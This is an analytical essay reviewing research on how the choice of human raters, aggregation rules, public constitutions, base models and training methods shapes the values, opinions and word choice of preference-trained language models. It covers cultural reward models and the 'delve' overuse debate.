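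An average over all prompts can also hide a large disagreement about a few. About 6.9% of the tagged prompts in the reward model's training data had sensitive content. Suppose that a new group of raters made the opposite choices on those prompts and the same choices on all the others. The reward model's accuracy on sensitive prompts would fall from 72.4% to 27.6%, but its overall accuracy would fall by only

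$$0.069 \times (72.4 - 27.6) \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

which is close to the 2.8-point drop that the team measured. Nothing suggests that the contractors really differed in this way. To rule it out, though, the team would have had to report sensitive prompts separately and recruit people who were likely to disagree about them.

### Training on one group at a time

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed both the raters and the aggregation rule. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

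All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The researchers generated the answers with an open model without safety filtering, which they sometimes told to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and about 85% of the time they disagreed.

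The team then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. In each comparison, the two groups supplied equal numbers of ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored each of the trained models' answers between 0 and 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness.

| Groups | How they rated the same answers | How the trained models differed |
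|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating | Training on women's ratings gave 0.035 less toxicity |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives had 27% higher odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness | Training on liberals' ratings gave 0.049 more emotional awareness |
| White and Black participants | Black participants had 44% higher odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness | Training on White participants' ratings gave 0.046 more emotional awareness |

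The differences in odds are smaller than they sound. If half of women would call an answer toxic, 18% lower odds for men mean that about 45% of men would. The differences between the models were also small, but they were statistically significant and consistent across the seven models. About five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware, for example.

Training on ratings from different groups produced measurably different models, even though all the raters judged answers from the same set. But most of what the models learned was probably common to the groups. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

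Ali and colleagues also chose these comparisons because the groups' ratings had already differed on those qualities. Many other differences they looked for did not appear. German and American participants did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, and political views had no significant effect on ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or bias. A group's ratings of one quality also had no significant effect on the model's score on the other. The figures in the table therefore apply to cases where groups disagree and shouldn't be taken as typical.

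Two features of the setting probably enlarged the effects. Men and women are more likely to disagree about hostile remarks on women than about a recipe, and the seven models were "uncensored" versions, whose toxicity could fall much further than a commercial assistant's. But the groups supplied very little data. Only 138 participants were Black, and each rated five answers, so each side of the ethnicity comparison had at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Thousands of ratings might have moved the models further apart.

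### Why favourable ratings can teach a model less

Conservatives and Black participants rated answers higher for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Ali and colleagues do not explain why.

One possible reason is that the rating scale stops at five. DPO learns only from differences between answers, so adding one point to every rating would leave the training pairs unchanged if the scale had no upper limit. Suppose a strict group rates five answers to a prompt 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. All ten pairs of answers then have a winner. A more generous group might rate each answer two points higher where the scale allows it, giving 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Three answers now tie, so only seven pairs have a winner, and the model cannot learn from these ratings how a good answer differs from an excellent one.

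The other possibility is that the groups and GPT-4o-mini rate emotional awareness differently. If Black participants recognised warmth in answers that GPT-4o-mini scored as 0, a model that learned their judgement perfectly, as the training intended, would still get a low score because the measurement was at fault.

Carelessness is a less likely cause, at least for the ethnicity comparison, because there is no sign that Black participants' ratings were unusually noisy. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Black participants scored 0.44 for their toxicity ratings and White participants 0.35. Ali and colleagues did not report the same figures for emotional awareness.

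The team checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. This suggests that it can recognise an insult, but doesn't show whether its standard is equally close to every group's. The researchers could have tested this by asking new conservative and liberal participants to compare the two models' answers. If conservatives preferred the model trained on conservatives' ratings, that model's lower score would not be a sign of failure.

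### Training on one country at a time

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) used PRISM's ratings to measure how well a reward model predicts the choices of the group it learned from. They trained a separate copy of a general reward model from the OpenAssistant project on each of seven countries' ratings, then tested each copy on other participants from the same country.

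| Country | Accuracy of the general model | Accuracy after training on the country's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% |

The average gain is modest, and the gain is close to zero for Australia and negative for South Africa. A few individuals could account for much of the variation. Fewer than 900 of PRISM's 1,500 participants came from outside the United States and Britain, and the researchers kept 15% of each country's participants for testing, so the average test group probably had fewer than 20 people.

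Even the gain for Mexico may not be specific to Mexican raters. The general model had learned from other kinds of data, so training on any country's PRISM ratings could teach it what PRISM conversations look like and how participants used the slider. If a model trained on Canadian ratings predicted Mexicans' choices just as well, the gain would not be due to nationality. To separate the two effects, each country's model would have to be tested on every other country's participants.

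Oh and colleagues also tried to isolate what was distinctive about each country by training only on the pairs where the participant had disagreed with the general model. Average accuracy on all of a country's pairs fell to 46.9%, which is worse than guessing. The model had in effect learned to reverse the general model's choices, which people in every country agree with more often than not. The training pairs also mixed any real cultural differences with every careless click that had gone against the general model.

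To counter this, the team gave less weight to the judgements that the general model found most surprising:

$$W = \min\left(e^{\,(r(y_w)-r(y_l))/T},\; 1\right)$$

Here $r(y_w)$ and $r(y_l)$ are the general model's scores for the answers that the participant preferred and rejected, and $T$ controls how quickly the weight falls. When $T$ is 1, a judgement to which the general model assigned a 10% probability counts one-ninth as much as one it predicted. Combining this rule with a tuned version of the filter raised average accuracy to 63.4%, 1.3 points above ordinary training on all of a country's ratings.

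This is a reasonable way to reduce mistakes, but it also lets a model built on other people's preferences affect how much local opinions count. The more a Chilean participant disagreed with that general model, the less their view affected the Chilean model. Oh and colleagues do not assume that the general model is correct, and they want to keep subtle cultural differences while limiting extreme ones. Developers who use the method should at least recognise that it gives less weight to a country's views the more strongly they differ from the general model.

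Differences between countries have been clearer when the training data was designed to contain them. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started with the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and kept only the questions about how people ought to behave. They then used language models to turn each person's answers into realistic requests for advice, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that conflicted with them. This produced about 500,000 training pairs.

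The team used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the preference pairs for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It then gave the models 900 dilemmas, such as whether to award bonuses equally or on merit, and had GPT-5 Mini place their answers on nine cultural dimensions. Training reduced the average distance from the country's own scores by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. These included telling the model which country the user came from and training it on Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment data.

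In a separate blind comparison, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country's values. This is better evidence than an AI judge's score alone, though the researchers had chosen the 36 prompts on which the models' scores differed most. The test shows that people could recognise the difference where it was large, but not how often they would notice it in ordinary use.

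The experiment also differs from ordinary preference training because no respondent compared two answers. Language models predicted what a person with certain survey answers would prefer, and may have made that person seem more consistent or more stereotypical than they were. The target scores came from a study of middle managers, who are not a cross-section of any country. Agarwal and colleagues show that a small model can learn a country's values from preference pairs when the two answers in each pair express clearly different values. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that training hardly moved a model towards a chosen value until the available answers varied enough to express it.

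Other work on culture is inconclusive. *CARE* (2025) trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on human ratings of how culturally appropriate answers were, and found that DPO and two similar methods performed about equally well. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) trained models on survey answers from 12 countries and claims in its subtitle that fine-tuning on surveys erases variation between cultures. If so, survey data may preserve national differences less reliably than the results from *PLURAL* suggest.

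### The same raters, counted differently

Ali and colleagues also used everybody's toxicity ratings and changed only the rule for combining them. The table shows how much each rule reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models. The amounts of data are calculated from the study's totals because it does not report how many training pairs each rule produced.

| Rule | What training used | Approximate amount of data | Reduction in toxicity |
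|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | Every person's rating | 5,475 ratings | 0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating of each answer, rounded | 1,761 labels | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | 1,761 labels | 0.158 |
| Random selection | One person's rating of each answer | 1,761 labels | 0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only answers that everyone had rated the same | About 260 labels | 0.039 |

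The best and worst rules differ by 0.203, nearly six times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that removing it weakens training. But the rules also leave different amounts of data. Full consensus discards about 85% of the answers, and a model trained on 260 labels will usually change less than one trained on thousands, regardless of what the raters disagreed about.

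Averaging and majority voting are easier to compare because both give each answer one label. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did, which is still twice the effect of changing the raters' gender. Much of this gap may come from the small number of raters. When two raters disagree, there is no majority, so one rating is picked at random. If three raters choose independently and use all five points of the scale equally often, all three ratings differ 48% of the time, and one is again picked at random. That would explain why majority voting did little better than random selection. Majority voting would lose much less information with 50 raters for each answer, or with only two options.

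Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, which also weakens the case that models benefit when training preserves disagreement. An average of 3 can mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5, so averaging hides dissent just as majority voting does. More likely, training should use all the raters' judgements, whether or not it preserves the differences between them.

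A model can get a lower toxicity score while representing its raters less well. If half the raters find an answer acceptable, a model that never gives it will score better than one that gives it occasionally, even though the second is closer to what the raters said. Ali and colleagues argue that including more views makes models safer. Their results support this for toxicity as GPT-4o-mini measures it, but a test of inclusion would have to measure whether people in the minority liked the answers.

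Simplifying the rating scale had a smaller effect in the same direction. The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point version by 0.225 and a two-point version by 0.198. Ties could be responsible here too. Five answers that each get a different rating from 1 to 5 form ten pairs with a winner. The three-point scale merges 1 and 2 into "disagree" and 4 and 5 into "agree", so only eight pairs have a winner. The two-point version also drops neutral ratings, which leaves four such pairs.

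The training method mattered more than the scale. When the team trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several of the model's own answers, reduced it by only 0.020. Two developers using the same ratings from the same raters could therefore end up with models that differ more than the models trained on men's and women's ratings did.

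Even the question raters answered had less effect than one might expect. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, and training on ratings of emotional awareness raised it by 0.083, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both kinds of feedback seem to have made these uncensored models' answers more civil in general. If nearly everyone prefers civility to abuse, that shared preference could outweigh the differences between groups of raters.

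### When raters agree too much or too little

An earlier experiment avoided the problem of unequal datasets. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) used the comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, keeping only those that more than one person had judged. In one comparison, 22 people split evenly between two summaries of a question about a road trip, while in another all 22 chose the same summary.

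The researchers trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, chosen for the highest agreement, for the lowest agreement, for a spread of agreement levels, or at random. They tested the models on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the spread of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was by far the least accurate.

They also measured how closely each reward model's scores followed experts' ratings of news summaries. In the table, 1 means the model and the experts ranked the summaries identically, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

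| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Spread of levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Keeping only comparisons with high agreement among raters changes what the reward model learns to value. The model becomes better at detecting factual errors and worse at judging whether a summary is well organised or covers the right points. Gooding and Mansoor attribute this to the gap in quality between the two summaries. People agree when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on such pairs may learn to spot obvious faults and little else.

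The experiment may slightly exaggerate the advantage of mixed agreement, because the test comparisons were also chosen at random and so resembled the mixed training sets more than the extreme ones. But with the amount of data held constant, the high-agreement set produced a good reward model. This makes it more likely that requiring full consensus did badly in Ali and colleagues' study mainly because it left so few examples.

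The explanation about quality suits summaries better than it suits politics or religion. An 11–11 split over two summaries about a road trip probably means they were about equally good, whereas the same split over whether a chatbot should recommend prayer could mean two groups have firm and opposite views.

### A constitution from the public

A developer can also change the written rules without changing the raters. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a team from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trained one model on principles from a sample of the American public and another on Anthropic's constitution. In both cases, a language model used the principles to judge the harmlessness of answers. The two models had the same starting point, human feedback on helpfulness, prompts and random seeds, so only the constitution differed.

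A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not balance the sample by race. The researchers also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because such people had given unusable answers in a pilot. The sample therefore represented Americans who already knew something about the technology.

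Participants used an online tool called Polis to vote on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers had started with 21 statements of their own, seven of which drew on Anthropic's constitution. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training couldn't meet, which left 275 statements.

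The next step decided which of these would reach the model. Polis sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying together the estimated shares of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

They accepted statements from the top down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each, so one with 80% in each would score 0.64 and fail. A statement with unanimous support in one group still needed about 72% in the other.

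The rule protects the smaller group from the majority by giving it a strong veto, but it also removes nearly everything on which the groups disagreed. Most statements were not very divisive, and Huang and colleagues conclude that people largely agreed about how chatbots should behave. Training on a constitution made only of shared views cannot test what would happen if a model followed one group's contested views. Steingrüber and Baum's worry about a lowest common denominator applies here, although 95 ideas is not a short list.

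Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Roughly half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. It put more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity, on presenting all sides and on access for people with disabilities. It was also more likely to describe what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

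| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as an Elo rating from human comparisons | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, as an Elo rating from human comparisons | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

People who compared the two models found little difference between them. The gap was 22 points, which on the usual Elo scale means one model wins about 53% of the time. The direction of the gap is unclear because the paper labels the score "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text.

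The public model did show less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, age and race. On contested topics, the two models sometimes behaved quite differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often the models differ.

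On a test based on American opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, it may have been following participants' votes for impartiality. A model that discusses politics the way the public wants may look unrepresentative of the public's own political views.

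The experiment isolates the effect of the constitution unusually well, but not the effect of asking the public. A few people wrote Anthropic's constitution, and another small group would have written a different one, which might also have stressed objectivity, phrased its rules positively and produced a less biased model. To learn what the thousand participants contributed, the researchers would have needed a third model, trained on a constitution by a second small group, and ideally several training runs for each constitution to show how much the results vary by chance.

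## Whose views released models express

Most of the training experiments used small open models. Researchers can study whose views a released assistant expresses by giving it survey questions and comparing its answers with those of different groups of people. This can show that the assistant resembles some groups more than others, but it is much harder to show that the raters are the reason.

### Comparing a model with a public

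The researcher gives the model a survey question with its list of possible answers, and records the probability that the model assigns to each answer. These probabilities can then be compared with the shares of a country's people who chose each answer. One common measure of the gap between two such distributions, $P$ and $Q$, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of them with their average, $M$:

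$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity score. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with 95% probability, while 60% of people in country X and 90% in country Y say yes. The model's similarity is 0.86 to X and 0.99 to Y, although most people in both countries agree with it. A high score therefore requires a model to match both the most popular answer and the spread of opinion.

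*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) used polls to compare models' opinions with those of 60 groups in the United States. The gap between the models and these groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it remained when the researchers steered the models towards a particular group. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and the models reflected the opinions of widowed people and people over 65 especially poorly. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) extended the method to surveys from many countries and found that Anthropic's Claude was closest to Western opinion.

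Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. Zhang and colleagues more recently compared 21 models and found that most were more secular than the people surveyed, which suggests that models still lean in a common direction.

None of these audits identifies the cause. A left-leaning answer could come from the model's initial training text, the sample answers it learned to imitate, the developer's written rules or the raters' choices. To separate these sources, researchers have to test a model at several stages of training, or change one source and keep the others fixed.

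### Before and after late training

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared two open base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with four chat models that developers had built from them. They used 245 survey questions that people in each of seven countries had answered. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more similar Llama 2's answers were to those of Americans than to those of people in three other countries.

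| Country compared with the US | Llama 2 base model | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chat models showed similar trends. All four were closer to Americans than to Nigerians, whereas the base models had been closer to Nigerians. The models' similarity to Germans and Australians, relative to Americans, did not change significantly.

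The choice of human raters cannot be the whole explanation for the shift towards American opinion, because only Llama 2 Chat learned from human ratings. The other three chat models, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, learned from GPT-4's judgements and shifted the same way, without their developers having to hire American raters. People who rated answers for GPT-4 may still have influenced these models indirectly.

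The shift may also partly reflect a change in how firmly the models answer. In the example above, a base model that said "yes" with a probability of 55% would have a similarity of nearly 1 to country X and 0.88 to country Y. If training raised that probability to 95%, the model would become closer to Y than to X, even though it favoured "yes" throughout. Base models often spread their probabilities widely because they have not yet learned to answer questions, so some of the movement between countries could come from firmer answers.

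Ryan and colleagues could not separate the effects of the training stages for Llama 2 Chat, because Meta had not released the version trained only on sample answers. They could do so for the other models, and in a test of dialects the sample answers had the larger effect. The models read transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word, then had to guess the word. Training on sample answers raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 points on transcripts of American English, 20.3 points on Nigerian English and 15.2 points on Indian English. Preference training then changed accuracy much less. The test measures how well a model understands people rather than whether it agrees with them, but it shows that a model can start to serve Americans better before preference training begins.

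The team also examined the reward model used to train Starling. They gave it 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score the same answer with each of 181 countries' names inserted. The model's ranking of 21 countries closely matched Americans' ratings of them in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. This does not prove that the preferences were specifically American, since people in many other countries would probably also put Canada above North Korea.

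Yet Starling's own ranking did not match the reward model's and stayed close to those of the other models built from Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions of this kind did not come up in preference training, so the reward model could not change the answers. If so, a reward model can reflect a rater pool's views without those views affecting the assistant.

### Following opinions through training

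In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models repeatedly during late training to see when their opinions changed. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, first on sample answers and then on preference pairs. At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to each of 550 questions adapted from PRISM, on subjects such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the subject.

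The sample answers had a large and early effect. The team used two popular collections: WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The collections differed in the same way, with about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive.

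Neither collection was designed to teach political opinions. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat was neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended not to take sides. That tendency could have come from OpenAI's raters, its written policies or both. Other developers then passed it on to their own models by training them on GPT-3.5's answers.

The team next trained the models on two preference datasets. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's judgements, and HH-RLHF contains those of Anthropic's crowdworkers. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage caused "minimal to no" change in the models' opinions. They attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers, which usually took the same position and differed mainly in style. Zhang and colleagues' models also hardly changed when trained on answers that expressed similar values.

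To test this explanation, they had a language model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained models to prefer one side. The table shows how the probability of a supportive answer on immigration changed under three training methods: PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm often used in RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model being trained with the starting model.

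| Method | UltraFeedback | Synthetic pairs that favoured support |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

The DPO results fit the explanation well. DPO hardly changed the model's support for immigration when the paired answers took similar positions, and changed it greatly when they took opposite ones. The other two methods don't show this pattern. SimPO had about the same effect on both datasets, and PPO had an effect only on the ordinary one. "Minimal" is also a questionable description of the UltraFeedback results. SimPO's increase of 0.18 was slightly larger than the increase from learning Alpaca's sample answers, and on climate change, PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27.

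The best-supported conclusion is that the same preferences can have very different effects depending on the training method. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes from PPO training with the synthetic pairs to PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they found larger changes when they reduced the penalty. If that penalty were high, a developer could replace every rater with someone of the opposite opinion and still see little difference in the model.

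### The same ratings with different base models

Bhatia and colleagues did not study the text that base models first learn from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested its influence by training reward models on the same ratings but starting from different base models. A reward model may keep some tendencies of the language model it is built from.

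The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, they compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built from Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built from Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

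They then compared ten leading reward models, using lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency", meaning individual achievement, or "communion", meaning relationships with others. For the reward models built on Gemma, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring words concerned communion and none concerned agency. For those built on Llama, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3, so they favoured communion much less strongly. The original Gemma and Llama language models showed the same difference before anyone had trained them on preferences.

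The team trained new reward models from small Gemma and Llama models, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two families narrowed during the first part of training and then stopped shrinking. Larger training sets left a smaller gap, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even after that many, reward models built from Qwen, a third family, still differed from both of the others.

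This is strong evidence that ratings alone don't determine a reward model's values. But it may exaggerate how much the base model matters in ordinary use. Raters usually compare whole paragraphs, so a reward model has to extrapolate from their choices to score a single word, and the base model's tendencies can affect such scores most. The team also trained only a small set of added weights rather than the whole network, which may have preserved more of the base model. Christian and colleagues reply that longer answers showed similar patterns in their earlier work, though they call that evidence preliminary.

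Starling's ranking of countries also suggests that preference data affect a model's behaviour on the subjects and kinds of answer they cover, while the base model's tendencies persist elsewhere. Recruiting different raters would therefore do little to change a model's answers on subjects that appear in none of their prompts.

### Do survey answers predict conversation?

Critics of opinion audits often object that a model may change its answer when the researcher rewords the question or reorders the options. Christian and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how stable models' preferences are. They cite a 2025 paper by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell whose title describes evaluations of models' cultural alignment as "randomness, not representation".

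The objection is serious for Ryan and colleagues' results because the differences between countries were only a few points. Random effects of wording should partly cancel out over 245 questions and would be unlikely to push all four chat models in the same direction, but a systematic effect would not cancel out. Even when both models are asked the same question, a base model that has not learned to follow instructions may favour whichever option comes first, whereas a chat model responds to what the options say.

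Christian and colleagues dealt with the problem by using 54 versions of their questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The preferences reversed for the questions about the worst thing, as they should if the reward models were responding to the meaning of the words.

Even a stable survey answer may not predict how a model responds in conversation. In a survey, the model has to choose an answer, while a user who asks about immigration may get a summary of both sides. The WildChat models often gave such neutral answers, and a multiple-choice test could have made them look partisan. The model that Huang and colleagues trained on a public constitution may have looked unrepresentative in surveys because it was impartial.

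The written answers that Bhatia and colleagues studied are closer to ordinary use, but they used GPT-4o to classify which answers were neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92%. Each question was also a single message, so the test does not show whether a model would keep its position if a user argued with it.

### Did raters teach ChatGPT to say "delve"?

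Researchers can study models' word choice without a survey by counting words in what the models write. The best-known case is "delve", which ChatGPT uses unusually often. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in scientific abstracts in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024.

A popular explanation is that "delve" came from the regional English of the people who trained the model. Hern (2024), in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, claimed that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. He suggested that workers had supplied training examples in their own English, which made the system write "slightly like an African". This explanation relies on the workers' sample answers at least as much as on their ratings. Ratings could have caused the effect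 only if raters from the region preferred answers containing the word more than other people do.

The evidence about regional usage is mixed. Juzek and Ward found no sign that "delve" and 20 other overused words were especially common in any one variety of English, but most of the collections they searched had only about a million words per variety, very little for studying a rare word. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a larger collection of news and found "delve into" most often in several Asian varieties, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, with Nigeria and Ghana ranking lower. This counts against treating the word as distinctively African, but Nigerians could still use it more than Americans do, and a version of the theory based on Asian raters remains possible.

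Juzek and Ward also tried to identify which stage of training causes the overuse. Abstracts written by ChatGPT were much more predictable to the chat version of Llama 2 than to the base version, which suggests that the overuse comes from late training, but not that it comes from ratings specifically. They then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The results were inconclusive. When an abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, participants tended to choose the other one, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT.

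Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. They identified words that the late-trained version of Llama 3.2 used more often than its base version, then made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many of these words and one with few. After they excluded careless participants, the rest chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

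Juzek and Ward report that this preference is statistically significant. However, their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, even though each person made up to 20 of them. Their second analysis accounts for repeated choices by the same person, but its reported significance comes from comparing the result with zero rather than with an even split. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

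If the preference for the wordier style is real, training could amplify it, as it could stressed raters' slight preference for comforting answers. With a drift penalty $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds of the wordier style would rise by a factor of about 2.6.

The experiment could not show that regional English was the reason. It had no comparison group from Europe or North America, and the researchers had removed "delve" from the test abstracts because of its reputation. Juzek and Ward suggest other possible causes. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Hurried raters from any region might also treat sophisticated words as a sign of quality.

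Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for a regional effect by comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. Between their releases, the data-labelling company Scale AI closed its platform to workers in Nigeria. Chooi compared how often each model used certain two-word sequences with how often they appear in Nigerian and American English. Late training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. After this training, Llama 2 also favoured "it is" over "it's", as formal Nigerian writing does.

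This is the most direct evidence that raters' English may affect a model's style, but it assumes that Nigerians worked on Llama 2, which Chooi infers from Meta's links with Scale AI. Meta probably also changed other parts of training between the two models. The American sample seems more conversational, with "do you" and "and then" among its distinctive word pairs, so the comparison may partly measure formality rather than nationality.

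Chooi's counts for "delve" itself don't support the Nigerian explanation. Llama 3.1, the later model, supposedly had no Nigerian raters, yet it produced 12 word pairs containing "delve", compared with 7 for Llama 2 in a slightly smaller sample. Chooi considers the numbers too small to settle the question.

People have acted on the theory's assumptions anyway. The investor Paul Graham wrote in 2024 that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. According to Ugwuanyi, Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school, and some feared that teachers would accuse foreign students of cheating. To test the theory properly, researchers would ask people from several regions to judge the same pairs of answers, including some with "delve", and then train a separate copy of one base model on each region's choices.
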